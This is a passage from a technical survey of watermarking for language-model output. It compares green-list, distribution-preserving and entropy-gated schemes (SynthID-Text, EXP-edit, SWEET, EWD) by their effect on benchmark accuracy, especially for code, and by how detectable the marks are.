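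Ajith and colleagues made the first broad case against relying on perplexity. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) had already warned that perplexity could miss factual errors, although its own question-answering, mathematics and code scores showed no significant loss. Ajith and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on nine tasks, with the three watermarks at matched detection rates. The loss from one setting of one watermark varied by task, whereas it should have been about the same on every task if perplexity predicted the damage. For LLaMA-7B with the green-list watermark, the corrected score was 0.99 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a story, 0.93 on English-to-French translation, 0.86 on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, and 0.84 on judging whether a film review was positive.

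The reasons for these differences are more useful than the figures, which come from very old models. In the film-review task, the model answers with one of two fixed labels, and the prompt always ends with the same words, so the watermark boosts the same label on every question. With OPT, another of the models, a quarter of the vocabulary was green. The chance that one particular label is green and the other red is therefore 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, and on a yes-or-no test this arrangement reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The endings in HellaSwag average 34 words, so each contains about the same share of green tokens and their ranking seldom changes. For the short reading answers, the model used greedy decoding, and its first choice usually led by more than delta.

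Ajith and colleagues suggest that stronger models lose less capability. That holds for the average, but on DROP the green-list score fell from 0.86 with LLaMA-7B to 0.81 with LLaMA-13B and 0.79 with the newer Llama 2.

Later work also suggests that perplexity is an unreliable measure of lost capability. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested watermarked models on medical examination questions, using 2,000 of them in one test. Under a green-list watermark, Gemma-3-12B's perplexity rose clearly but its accuracy did not fall, while UltraMedical-70B lost 31 points of accuracy under a watermark that raised its perplexity only moderately. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) generated several watermarked answers to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. This did not consistently reduce unsafe answers, but selecting answers with a reward model trained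 to score good behaviour did help. Perplexity can still serve as a quick check for incoherent text, provided that the evaluator checks for repetition separately.

### Judges and user ratings

One way to measure the loss is to ask people to judge the answers. Sander and colleagues showed 6,000 pairs of answers, one watermarked and one not, to three annotators per pair. The annotators preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unwatermarked one in 620, and the other 79% were ties. A statistical test put the true difference between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points, well within the 5 points the researchers had set as the smallest difference that mattered. This is good evidence about explanatory prose, but it doesn't apply to code or data formats because the model was told to write 50 to 150 words of natural prose without any formatting.

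Ratings collected from live traffic can also miss damage confined to a small share of requests. If 5% of requests are for code and a watermark breaks a tenth of the answers to them, it damages 0.5% of all answers. Even if every affected user complained, the difference would fall within a 5-point margin, and many wouldn't complain because they wouldn't notice the error. Google DeepMind's comparison of ratings from Gemini users has the same limitation.

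Language models that act as judges do notice some losses. *WaterBench* had GPT-4 grade watermarked answers and found that the grades reflected a decline in how well models followed instructions. But a judge can still miss a large loss, as the results of Ma and colleagues show. They worked with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. DLM-KGW is a green-list watermark adapted to such models, and DenMark is their own method, which steers the meaning of short stretches of text instead of single tokens. On prose from the model LLaDA1.5-8B, the two had the same average log-perplexity, 1.85, and GPT-4o-mini graded DLM-KGW slightly higher, at 7.53 against 7.39. Accuracy on four benchmarks looked very different:

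| Benchmark | Unmarked | DLM-KGW | DenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.97 | 52.63 | 63.63 |
| HellaSwag (choice of endings) | 76.33 | 72.46 | 76.34 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 84.28 | 73.58 | 83.95 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.62 | 53.22 | 51.78 |
| Average | 70.55 | 62.97 | 68.92 |

The largest losses came on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where the answer is a single letter, so changing one token can make it wrong. Ma and colleagues don't explain the drop. A likely cause is the effect that Ajith and colleagues found with fixed labels, since the candidates are always the same few letters. Part of the gap between the two watermarks could also come from a difference in strength, because Ma and colleagues matched them on text quality, not detection rate.

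Short-answer tests are an easy way to expose a large loss, but passing them proves little about longer tasks. DenMark kept its accuracy on the three multiple-choice tests but lost 5.8 points on GSM8K, where the model has to work through several steps. Its average fell by only 1.6 points.

### How many tasks

A model that solves a share p of N problems has a score with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

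A score of 80% on the 164 problems of HumanEval has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. The difference between two independent runs at that accuracy has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Gu and colleagues measured a 5.6-point fall in pass@1, or about nine problems. If each score came from a single run, the standard error of that difference would be 5 points without pairing the results by problem, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

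Pairing helps because the problems that come out the same in both runs cancel. Only those that change outcome add noise. If a share q of the problems change and the true loss is d, then detecting it 80% of the time, with the usual 5% significance level, takes

$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

problems. Suppose that 6% change and the loss is 1 point, which means that 3.5% go from right to wrong and 2.5% the other way. The formula gives about 4,700 problems. Without pairing, each run would need about 25,000. The number grows with the inverse square of the loss, so a 2-point loss takes about 1,200 problems and a half-point loss nearly 19,000.

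HumanEval is far too small for this. Six per cent of its 164 problems is about ten, and at least nine of those ten would have to go from right to wrong for the result to be significant, a net loss of almost 5 percentage points. More attempts per problem reduce the noise from random sampling but can't correct for an unrepresentative set of problems, so a deployer who wants to know about other code also needs more problems. The value of q depends on the model and the temperature, and the deployer can get a first estimate by running the unmarked model twice with different seeds.

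A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no loss. Sander and colleagues counted answers in the wrong script, such as a Japanese question answered in Latin letters. Only the watermarked answer had this fault in 52 pairs, and only the unwatermarked one in 39. McNemar's test, which compares two such counts, found no significant difference (p = 0.21). The best estimate is still an increase of 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 0.1 to an increase of 0.5. The deployer has to decide whether half a point is acceptable, preferably by setting a capability budget (the largest acceptable loss) before seeing the results. The whole interval should then lie below that budget. If the true loss is zero and 6% of outcomes change, showing that the loss is under 1 point takes about 4,700 problems.

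### Rerunning with other seeds and keys

These formulas treat each problem as a separate trial, but all the problems in a run share one watermark key. Sander and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how much this matters. Their watermark preserves each next-token distribution when averaged over keys, so in theory it should have almost no effect on capability. But in a first test with the model Qwen 3.5-27B, it seemed to reduce the HumanEval score from 97.0% to 93.3% at a temperature of 0.6, and from 98.2% to 94.5% at a temperature of 1, a loss of six problems in each case. Every program that failed only with the watermark had the same error: it used a type such as `List[...]` without importing it.

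They then repeated five benchmarks at the lower temperature, with five seeds for the unmarked model and five keys for the marked one. In one version of the marked runs, the program switched off the watermark wherever the preceding tokens had already appeared in the same output. The table gives means and standard deviations in per cent.

| Benchmark | Unmarked | Marked | Marked, except after repeats |
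|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 40.8 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |
| HumanEval | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
| MBPP | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 |
| MMLU | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 |

The loss on HumanEval had disappeared, and the watermarked model scored slightly higher. A single-run difference of 3 or 4 points on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of damage, even when there is a plausible cause. Similarly, a 1-point drop on HumanEval is weak evidence that a watermark is harmless.

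Sander and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic loss, because the differences lie within about one standard deviation. That standard is lenient, since the standard error of a five-run mean is less than half the standard deviation. The differences are still not significant when judged by the standard error, but both marked versions score about half a point lower on MBPP, and five runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

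On HumanEval, the scores varied more between keys (a standard deviation of 2.4 points) than between seeds (0.9 points). Five values are too few to be sure of this, but it has a plausible explanation. The watermark computes its random numbers from the key and the three preceding tokens, and answers to programming problems tend to open with the same few tokens. One key could therefore lead the model to skip the import line in many answers, much as one key favours the same label on every question in the tests of Ajith and colleagues. An average over keys would hide such a fault, but a deployer who used only that key would be fully exposed to it. The key to be deployed therefore needs its own test, alongside tests of several other keys to show how much of its score is due to luck.

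## Watermarks that preserve the model's distribution

A green-list watermark breaks code because it moves probability from right tokens to wrong ones. Other watermarks avoid this by replacing the random numbers used to sample each token with numbers that look random but are computed from a secret key. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether the text fits them. Averaged over keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it, so the watermark adds no errors on average. But it can only use positions where the model has several plausible tokens, and code has few such positions.

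### Gumbel sampling

Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), described a scheme of this kind that he had devised at OpenAI. His colleague Hendrik Kirchner had built a prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal. The method usually goes by the name of Gumbel sampling or exponential sampling. At each step:

1. The program hashes the last few tokens together with the secret key.
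2. It uses the hash to generate a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
3. It raises each token's r to the power of 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and writes the token with the highest result.

Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01. If the right token gets an r of 0.3 and the alternative gets 0.98, the results are 0.30 and 0.13, so the right token is chosen. The alternative would need an r above about 0.988 to be chosen instead. Over all possible values of r, the alternative is chosen exactly 1% of the time. This is because −ln r behaves like the waiting time for a random event, and dividing it by p makes the event p times as frequent. The token with the highest result is the one whose event happens first, and each event's chance of happening first is proportional to its frequency.

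The detector recomputes r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r). Unmarked text scores 1 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Marked text scores higher because the watermark tends to pick tokens with a high r. If every position is an even choice between two tokens, the average is 1.5, and reaching an expected z of 4 takes 64 tokens. If every position has one token with probability 0.99 and a single rival, the average is 1.048, and the same z takes about 6,900 tokens. Nearly 90% of the 0.048 excess comes from the 1% of draws that pick the rival, because the rival is rarely picked unless its r is close to 1. So at forced positions, where one token is nearly certain, the signal still consists mostly of errors, but the model would have made them at the same rate without the watermark.

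In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) showed that, with a slightly simpler score, a token with probability p contributes an expected signal of exactly 1 − p. They call the average of 1 − p over a text its watermark potential. On news text, this was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, and they could reliably detect the watermark in 35 tokens from either model even after random edits to 40–50% of them. For Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions, the watermark potential was only 0.28. They detected the watermark in about a quarter of its answers at a 1% significance level, although the median answer had around 100 tokens.

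They also proved that no watermark design can avoid this limit. If marked text has the same distribution as unmarked text and its watermark potential is close to zero, any detector's false-positive and false-negative rates add up to nearly 1, which is little better than a coin toss.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, replaces the single comparison with a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the procedure:

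1. The program hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each layer of the tournament.
3. The program draws candidates from the model's distribution: two for a tournament of one layer, four for two layers, and 2^m for m layers. A likely token usually appears many times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher first-layer score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
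5. The winners meet in new pairs under the second-layer scores, and so on until one token is left.

The detector averages the scores of a text's tokens over all layers, which gives about 0.5 for unmarked text and more for marked text.

A match can favour a high score only if the two candidates are different tokens. When two tokens are equally likely, two independent draws differ half the time. When one token has probability 0.99 and a single rival has the rest, they differ 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 of the time, or about 2%. Different tokens still have the same score in half of cases, so the first layer decides only about 1% of matches at the 0.99 position. The winner has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases at the even choice and in 50.5% at the 0.99 position. With a single layer, reaching an expected z of 4 takes 256 tokens at even choices or about 163,000 at 0.99 positions.

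More layers give more signal per token, and Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30. That would take over a billion candidates, but a program can calculate the outcome without drawing them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give the formula for one layer:

$$p'(x) = \big(1 + g(x) - q\big)\,p(x)$$

Here g(x) is the token's score and q is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. At the 0.99 position, the right token's probability falls to 0.9801 if only the rival scores 1, and rises to 0.9999 if only the right token does. If both tokens have the same score, it stays at 0.99. Its average is exactly 0.99, whereas a green-list watermark with a delta of 2 lowers the average to 0.977.

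Each layer also leaves the next one less choice between tokens. If two tokens start out equally likely, one layer changes their probabilities to 75:25 in half of the cases, so two draws for the second layer differ 44% of the time instead of 50%. Dathathri and colleagues proved that this reduction happens for every distribution in which more than one token is possible. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) extends the result to all existing distribution-preserving watermarks that work in layers, and reports better detection when each layer is weaker, which leaves more choice for later layers.

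SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting that uses more than two candidates in each match, which strengthens the watermark but changes the average probabilities. With three candidates and one layer, a correct token with a probability of 0.99 drops to 0.988 on average. This raises the risk of a wrong token by about a quarter, and further layers raise it more. Dathathri and colleagues found that this setting made watermarked text easier to detect than a green-list watermark did, for the same change in log-perplexity. However, they tested explanatory answers, and perplexity is a poor guide to whether code still works.

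In the non-distortionary setting, their detector beat Gumbel sampling on explanatory answers of the same length. The advantage was larger at low temperatures and small when entropy was high. Both methods work on the distribution left after temperature and any top-k or top-p cut-off are applied, so neither can watermark text produced by greedy decoding.

### One key and many answers

The weakest form of the guarantee is that the probability of any single token, averaged over random seeds, does not change. Stronger forms cover a whole response or a series of responses. If the guarantee covers a whole response, the expected value of any score that depends on one response, such as pass@1, is also unchanged. However, these guarantees hold on average over keys and may not hold for the single key a deployer normally uses.

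*Watermarking Large Language Models* (Mao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two tokens, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. One watermark always writes A under 80% of keys and B under the other 20%. Another gives A a probability of 0.9 under half of the keys and 0.7 under the rest. Both preserve the original probabilities when averaged over all keys, but if B is a mistake, the first watermark makes it certain for a fifth of deployers.

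Gumbel sampling is of the first type, because the key and the context completely determine the chosen token. This hardly matters over varied text, since each new context brings new random numbers and their effects average out. It matters when many answers share a context, such as the opening lines of a Python program. If the right token has a probability of 0.99 there, one key in a hundred produces a wrong token every time. With 100 such contexts in common use, 63% of keys would produce a wrong token in at least one of them. Tournament sampling with one layer has a much weaker effect, but each added layer concentrates the probability and brings it closer to Gumbel sampling. Errors that depend on the key may be why the HumanEval scores that Sander and colleagues measured varied so much between keys.

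Mao and colleagues propose a watermark called STA-1, for "sampling one then accepting". It splits the vocabulary into green and red lists, as the green-list watermark does, but adds nothing to the logits. The program draws a token and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the program draws again and keeps the second token whatever its colour. When half the vocabulary is green, this gives the same probabilities as one layer of a SynthID-Text tournament, so a correct token with a probability of 0.99 never falls below 0.98. Mao and colleagues prove that, where one token dominates, that token's probability varies less between keys under STA-1 than under three earlier distribution-preserving watermarks.

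Their experimental evidence for a lower risk is weaker. They ran HumanEval under ten keys and, for each problem solved at least once, counted how many of the ten programs passed. STA-1 averaged more than 3.1, and the other watermarks averaged less than 2.9. But the unmarked model's pass@1 and pass@10 imply an average of about 2.6, lower than for any of the watermarks. A method can raise its average by solving fewer different problems, so the average is a poor measure of damage.

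Repeated contexts within one answer cause a more visible fault. Kuditipudi and colleagues asked Alpaca-7B for lists, using Gumbel sampling seeded by a hash of the preceding token. Items in a list follow the same comma or line break, so the sampler used the same random numbers to choose each item's first token, and the lists degenerated into repetition. Hashing four tokens greatly reduced the problem, but some text was still noticeably repetitive. Hashing four tokens also makes the watermark easier to remove, because changing one token disrupts the signal at the next four.

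SynthID-Text handles this with repeated context masking, which turns the watermark off wherever a context recurs in the same response. This extends the guarantee from single tokens to the whole response. Code contains many repeated sequences, so masking probably removes more of the signal from code than from prose.

Masking within one response does not preserve variety between responses when a user asks the same question twice. *MirrorMark* (2026) notes that Gumbel sampling always returns the same token for the same prompt and key, while SynthID-Text keeps some randomness. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their standard configuration still reduces the variety between responses. The program could remember contexts across many responses, but that weakens the watermark signal and takes more computation.

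Results from Mao and colleagues are consistent with such a loss of variety. They tested five distribution-preserving configurations on HumanEval. Four had a slightly higher pass@1 than the unmarked model, but all five had a lower pass@5 and pass@10. The largest drop in pass@10 was from 53.7% to 47.0%, or 11 of the 164 problems. That drop could still be chance, but developers should check for lost variety in coding tools that generate several attempts and keep one that passes the tests.

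Kuditipudi and colleagues use a long secret sequence of random numbers instead of hashing the text. Their program starts each answer at a random point in the sequence, and the detector searches for where the text fits. The most robust version, EXP-edit, is Gumbel sampling with a detector that allows for inserted and deleted tokens. A prompt can have at most one distinct answer per starting point, so a longer sequence allows more answers, but it also slows detection. Mao and colleagues needed four hours to check 500 texts with a detector of this family and 46 seconds by counting green tokens.

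### Ratings from Gemini users

In the largest test of quality, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a model with non-distortionary SynthID-Text and an equal number to the same model without it. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up share of all ratings was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down share was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

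Because the assignment was random and the requests were real and varied, this is strong evidence that the watermark did not make Gemini noticeably worse overall. A software fault that garbled one answer in twenty would almost certainly have shown up in the ratings. But each user saw only one version and so could not compare the two, and unrated responses did not count. The ratings could also miss damage confined to the small share of requests for code or data, and they don't measure whether the detector would have recognised the watermarked answers.

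In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side. The answers were Gemma 7B-IT's responses to 3,000 requests for explanations. Raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The results of both tests are consistent with the theory, which predicts no average loss in quality.

### EXP-edit on code

*Who Wrote this Code?* tested EXP-edit on programming problems with StarCoder, an open model for code. It used a low temperature, as is usual when measuring pass@1, then repeated the test at a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut-off.

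| Benchmark | Pass@1 unmarked / marked, low temperature | AUROC, low temperature | Pass@1 unmarked / marked, temperature 1 | AUROC, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 33.4 / 33.6 | 0.489 | 18.3 / 19.3 | 0.733 |
| MBPP (Python) | 37.8 / 37.5 | 0.536 | 21.4 / 22.7 | 0.744 |
| DS-1000 (Python data science) | 26.3 / 26.2 | 0.546 | 12.7 / 12.7 | 0.743 |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 29.4 / 28.3 | 0.605 | 18.2 / 16.7 | 0.749 |
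| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 31.5 / 32.1 | 0.486 | 13.9 / 14.3 | 0.828 |

At the low temperature, the watermark barely changed pass@1, but the detector mostly performed close to chance. On HumanEval, it identified 8.5% of watermarked programs, with a false-positive rate just under 5%.

Raising the temperature gave the watermark more randomness to use, but it lowered the unmarked model's pass@1 on HumanEval by 15 points. The watermark did not cause that drop, since it preserved the distribution it was given, but a deployer who raises the temperature to make the mark detectable still ends up with more broken programs. In the same experiments, an ordinary green-list watermark reached an AUROC of 0.904 on HumanEval with a pass@1 of 25.3. Adding bias to a sharp distribution therefore did less harm than flattening the distribution to avoid bias.

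EXP-edit's detector may be partly responsible for the failure, because it loses sensitivity by trying many alignments. Mao and colleagues used simpler detectors for most of their distribution-preserving watermarks and did somewhat better on HumanEval, with AUC values of 0.67 to 0.68 for the best two. They tested older Llama-based models that solved only about 14% of the problems on the first attempt. These AUC values are still far too low to justify accusing anyone of submitting machine-written code.

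### Undetectable watermarks and pseudorandom codes

A stronger guarantee from cryptography, called undetectability, requires that nobody without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output by any feasible computation, however many queries they make. This rules out the visible repetition and the loss of variety described above. Christ, Gunn and Zamir built the first undetectable scheme, but its detector needs a large block of text to survive unchanged.

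Pseudorandom codes make undetectable watermarks more robust. They produce strings of bits that look random to outsiders but that the key holder can recognise even after many of the bits have changed. The program tries to make the text follow such a string. Suppose the model writes only zeros and ones. Where the two are equally likely, the program can write the code's bit every time, and since that bit looks like a coin toss, the model's distribution is unchanged. Where the model gives 1 a probability of 0.99, the program writes 1 whenever the code has a 1. When the code has a 0, it can write 0 only 2% of the time, which keeps the overall probability of 0 at 1%. The text then matches the code in 51% of such positions, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

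A forced token is therefore like a transmission error, and the error-correcting code can fix some of these. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous that has reached "Tyrannosaurus". The next token is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" stands for the wrong bit, their program writes it anyway and relies on the code to correct the bit. The code can correct only so many errors, though, and a long forced passage uses up the corrections meant for users' edits.

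Earlier robust schemes assumed that a constant fraction of the tokens in any long enough stretch of text carries entropy that grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, unless the deployer knew a good deal about the model's output in advance. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) reduced the requirement to about one bit each in a constant fraction of the tokens, regardless of vocabulary size. They measure entropy by how surprising the written tokens were, so a token that had a probability of 0.5 carries one bit.

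With so little entropy, no scheme can survive every kind of edit. Mazor and colleagues imagine a model that writes a long sequence of "Zero" and "One", each with a probability of one half. By changing half of the words, an attacker can turn the text into any of half of all possible sequences. Either one of those edits removes the watermark, or the detector flags at least half of all random sequences. Their own results cover the following edits:

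| Edits the watermark survives | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Random replacement of just under half of the tokens | Learning parity with noise is very hard |
| The same, plus random deletion of nearly any share of the tokens | The same, and the errors in the code behave like independent coin tosses |
| The same replacements and deletions | A binary code that tolerates deliberate replacements together with random deletions, which nobody has yet built |
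| A very small share of edits of any kind, including deliberate ones | A newer conjecture about permuted codes |

Learning parity with noise is the problem of recovering a hidden string of bits from sums of those bits when some of the sums are wrong. In random replacement, the attacker decides in advance what may replace each token, such as a synonym or a blank, but which tokens change is random. This describes crude automatic rewording better than deliberate editing of the most revealing words by a person.

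Mazor and colleagues call the coin-toss assumption in the second row rather unrealistic, because the tokens of real text depend on each other and vary widely in entropy. A user can violate the assumption by asking the model for an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis. The emojis carry no entropy, so the errors fall in a pattern. A different scheme, from *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), tolerates deliberate edits to nearly all of the tokens but needs a very large vocabulary and much more entropy per token.

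The one-bit requirement is realistic for some text, such as the mathematical reasoning in which Wang and colleagues found about a fifth of the positions at least roughly as uncertain as a coin toss. In the graphics-processor code from gpt-oss-120b, at most 6 to 8% of the tokens can carry a full bit each when average entropy is at its lowest. The theorem allows any fixed fraction, but a smaller fraction requires longer text. The results are also asymptotic, so they guarantee detection for long enough outputs but don't give the number of tokens needed. A 60-token function with four or five full-bit positions has at most a few dozen likely variants, which is too few for any distribution-preserving watermark to identify it reliably.

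## Applying the watermark only where the model is uncertain

Distribution-preserving watermarks such as EXP-edit leave code intact but are hard to detect in it, while a green-list watermark breaks programs when it is strong enough to detect. Entropy gating is a compromise that applies the green list's bias only at positions where entropy exceeds a threshold, so forced tokens keep their original probabilities. *Who Wrote this Code?* introduced the best-known version, SWEET (Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding), for programming.

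### How SWEET works

At each step of generation:

1. The program runs the model and computes the Shannon entropy of the next-token probabilities.
2. It compares the entropy with a fixed threshold, τ.
3. If the entropy is above τ, it adds delta to the green logits, as an ordinary green-list watermark does. Otherwise it leaves the logits alone.
4. It draws the next token.

The detector runs the model over the finished text to recompute the entropy at each position, then applies the usual z-test only to the positions where entropy exceeds the threshold τ.

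Leaving forced tokens out of the count makes the watermark easier to detect. Suppose a function has 60 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the bias makes 16 of the 20 uncertain tokens green. The other 40 tokens are forced, and half of them happen to be green. Counting all 60 tokens gives 36 green, against 30 expected by chance, for a z-score of 1.5. The z-score rises to 2.7 if only the uncertain tokens are counted, since 16 are green and 10 are expected. The excess is six tokens in both cases, but counting the forced tokens adds noise.

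The detector can also ignore too much. *Who Wrote this Code?* proves that gating raises the guaranteed minimum of z as long as the ignored share of tokens satisfies

$$\frac{N^l}{N} \le 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha \bar S - 1}{\alpha \bar S^h - 1}\right)^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{\delta}}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}$$

where S̄ is the average spike entropy of the whole text and S̄^h is the average above the threshold. With a delta of 2, half the vocabulary green, and averages of 0.608 and 0.82, the detector could ignore up to 97% of the tokens and still come out ahead.

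The thresholds are in nats. If a position has only two possible tokens, a threshold of 0.3 exempts it when the likelier one has a probability above about 0.91, and a threshold of 0.6 exempts it above about 0.71. A threshold of 1.2 exempts every choice between two or three tokens. But many unlikely tokens can together raise the entropy above a threshold even when one token is very likely. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.02 nats. A threshold of 0.9 doesn't exempt that position, and a delta of 2 lowers the right token's average probability to 0.81.

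### Results with StarCoder

*Who Wrote this Code?* compares SWEET with the plain green list on programs generated by StarCoder at a temperature of 0.2. It tries several values of delta and the green share, and four thresholds for SWEET. The table gives each method's best pass@1 with an AUROC of at least 0.9, except for the plain green list on C++, where the AUROC only reached 0.887. The detection rates in brackets are for a false-positive rate just under 5%.

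| Benchmark | Unmarked | Plain green list | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 33.4 | 25.3 (65.2%) | 32.6 (83.5%) |
| MBPP (Python) | 37.8 | 24.2 (71.8%) | 33.2 (54.8%) |
| DS-1000 (Python data science) | 26.3 | 8.6 (79.3%) | 18.8 (64.9%) |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 29.4 | 25.9 (60.4%) | 29.0 (70.7%) |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 31.5 | 9.5 (87.2%) | 22.6 (87.8%) |

SWEET lowers the HumanEval score by less than a point, while the plain green list lowers it by eight. But SWEET still reduces the number of problems solved by over a quarter on DS-1000, and by about as much on Java. The DS-1000 score drops from 26.3% to 18.8%, which means about 75 fewer working programs out of 1,000 problems. Even with these losses, the detector misses a third of the marked programs and wrongly flags almost one in twenty human-written programs.

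This is likely because a model can be uncertain where only one answer is right. Data-science code depends on the exact names and arguments of library functions, and a model that solves only a quarter of the problems must often be unsure which function to call. Entropy gating exempts only the tokens the model is confident about, so the bias still applies where the model is already prone to error. Facts are affected in the same way, and SWEET can lose more factual accuracy than the plain green list when both are equally detectable.

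The comparison is also not fully matched, because the plain green list had the higher detection rate on MBPP and DS-1000. Part of SWEET's advantage in pass@1 therefore comes from its weaker watermark. A second comparison in the same paper allows each method to lose about 10% of its pass@1 and reports the best detection rate within that limit. On MBPP, SWEET detected 59.0% of the marked programs with a pass@1 of 33.8, and the plain green list detected 17.8% with a pass@1 of 34.5. On DS-1000 the rates were 38.4% and 15.2%, with almost equal pass@1. SWEET's advantage is therefore real, although the settings were chosen on the same problems used for scoring, which inflates the results of both methods.

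The pattern also holds for a general-purpose model. Llama 2 13B solved 17.3% of HumanEval problems without a watermark, 15.5% with SWEET and 9.2% with the plain green list. Detection AUROC was again above 0.9 for both watermarks.

### Choosing the threshold

With a threshold of zero, SWEET is the same as the plain green-list watermark. As the threshold rises, the watermark applies to fewer tokens and pass@1 rises toward the unmarked score. Detection improves at first because the detector stops counting tokens that carry little signal, then declines because too few marked tokens are left. With a delta of 3 and a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list, *Who Wrote this Code?* found the best detection at thresholds of about 0.3 to 0.9.

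A deployer can estimate the peak without generating any marked text. For a text of fixed length, z is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{N^h}{N}}\left(\frac{N_G^h}{N^h} - \gamma\right)$$

where N is the number of tokens, N^h is how many of them are above the threshold, and N_G^h is how many of those are green. A good threshold therefore keeps a large share of the tokens and a large excess of green ones among them. *Who Wrote this Code?* estimates both quantities by running StarCoder once over CodeSearchNet, a collection of human-written code. At every position it records the entropy and the chance of drawing a green token after adding delta, averaged over 500 random splits of the vocabulary. This put the best threshold between 0.82 and 0.87.

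That calibration maximises detection without accounting for broken programs. A deployer who cares about both should start from the estimated peak and raise the threshold until detection falls to the lowest acceptable rate, since a higher threshold generally means less damage.

The threshold doesn't carry over from one model to another. *Who Wrote this Code?* tested watermarking on whole Python classes with StarCoder-Instruct, a version of StarCoder tuned to follow instructions. Its entropy was so much lower than the base model's that the paper searched thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and values of delta up to 20. A threshold of 0.9 from the base model would have left very little of the text watermarked. With the retuned settings, SWEET detected 92% of the classes, and pass@5 fell from 14.0% to 13.0%.

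A high threshold also concentrates the watermark in tokens that are easy to change. Across the thresholds tested, variable names and other identifiers rose from 26% to 63% of the marked tokens, and the share of keywords such as `if` and `return` also rose. When *Who Wrote this Code?* replaced all variable names with random strings in 273 MBPP programs, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8. Most code editors can rename a variable throughout a file in one step, so a user can weaken the watermark without understanding the program.

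### Weighting tokens at detection

SWEET treats a position just above the threshold the same as one where hundreds of tokens are plausible. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, replaced the cut-off with a sliding scale. Their detector, EWD, gives each token a weight W equal to its spike entropy minus the lowest possible value, and computes

$$z' = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} W_i - \gamma \sum_i W_i}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\sum_i W_i^2}}$$

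where the first sum covers only the green tokens. With a delta of 2 and half the vocabulary green, a position with an even choice between two tokens counts about 23 times as much as one where the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival has the rest. EWD needs no threshold and leaves generation alone.

Lu and colleagues calculated error rates for a 200-token text with an average spike entropy of 0.608, using a z threshold of 2. A plain count of green tokens would miss 84.1% of such texts, SWEET's detector 41.7% and EWD 33.4%. These figures are pessimistic because the calculation assumes the guaranteed minimum number of green tokens, but their experiments produced the same ranking. They watermarked StarCoder programs with a delta of 2 and ran all three detectors on the same text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the plain count detected 33.1% of the HumanEval programs, SWEET's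 detector 45.5% and EWD 46.6%. On MBPP, the rates were 11.5%, 40.9% and 56.7%. For news text, all three detected at least 98%.

EWD improves detection but can't repair a program that the watermark has already broken, so it reduces the damage only if the deployer also lowers delta. Ajith and colleagues found that delta could be lowered from 2.13 to 1.72. If half the vocabulary is green, that reduction lowers the average risk of a wrong token at a nearly forced position from 2.6 to 1.9 times the unmarked risk, which removes about 40% of the errors the watermark adds.

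### Evidence in low-entropy tokens

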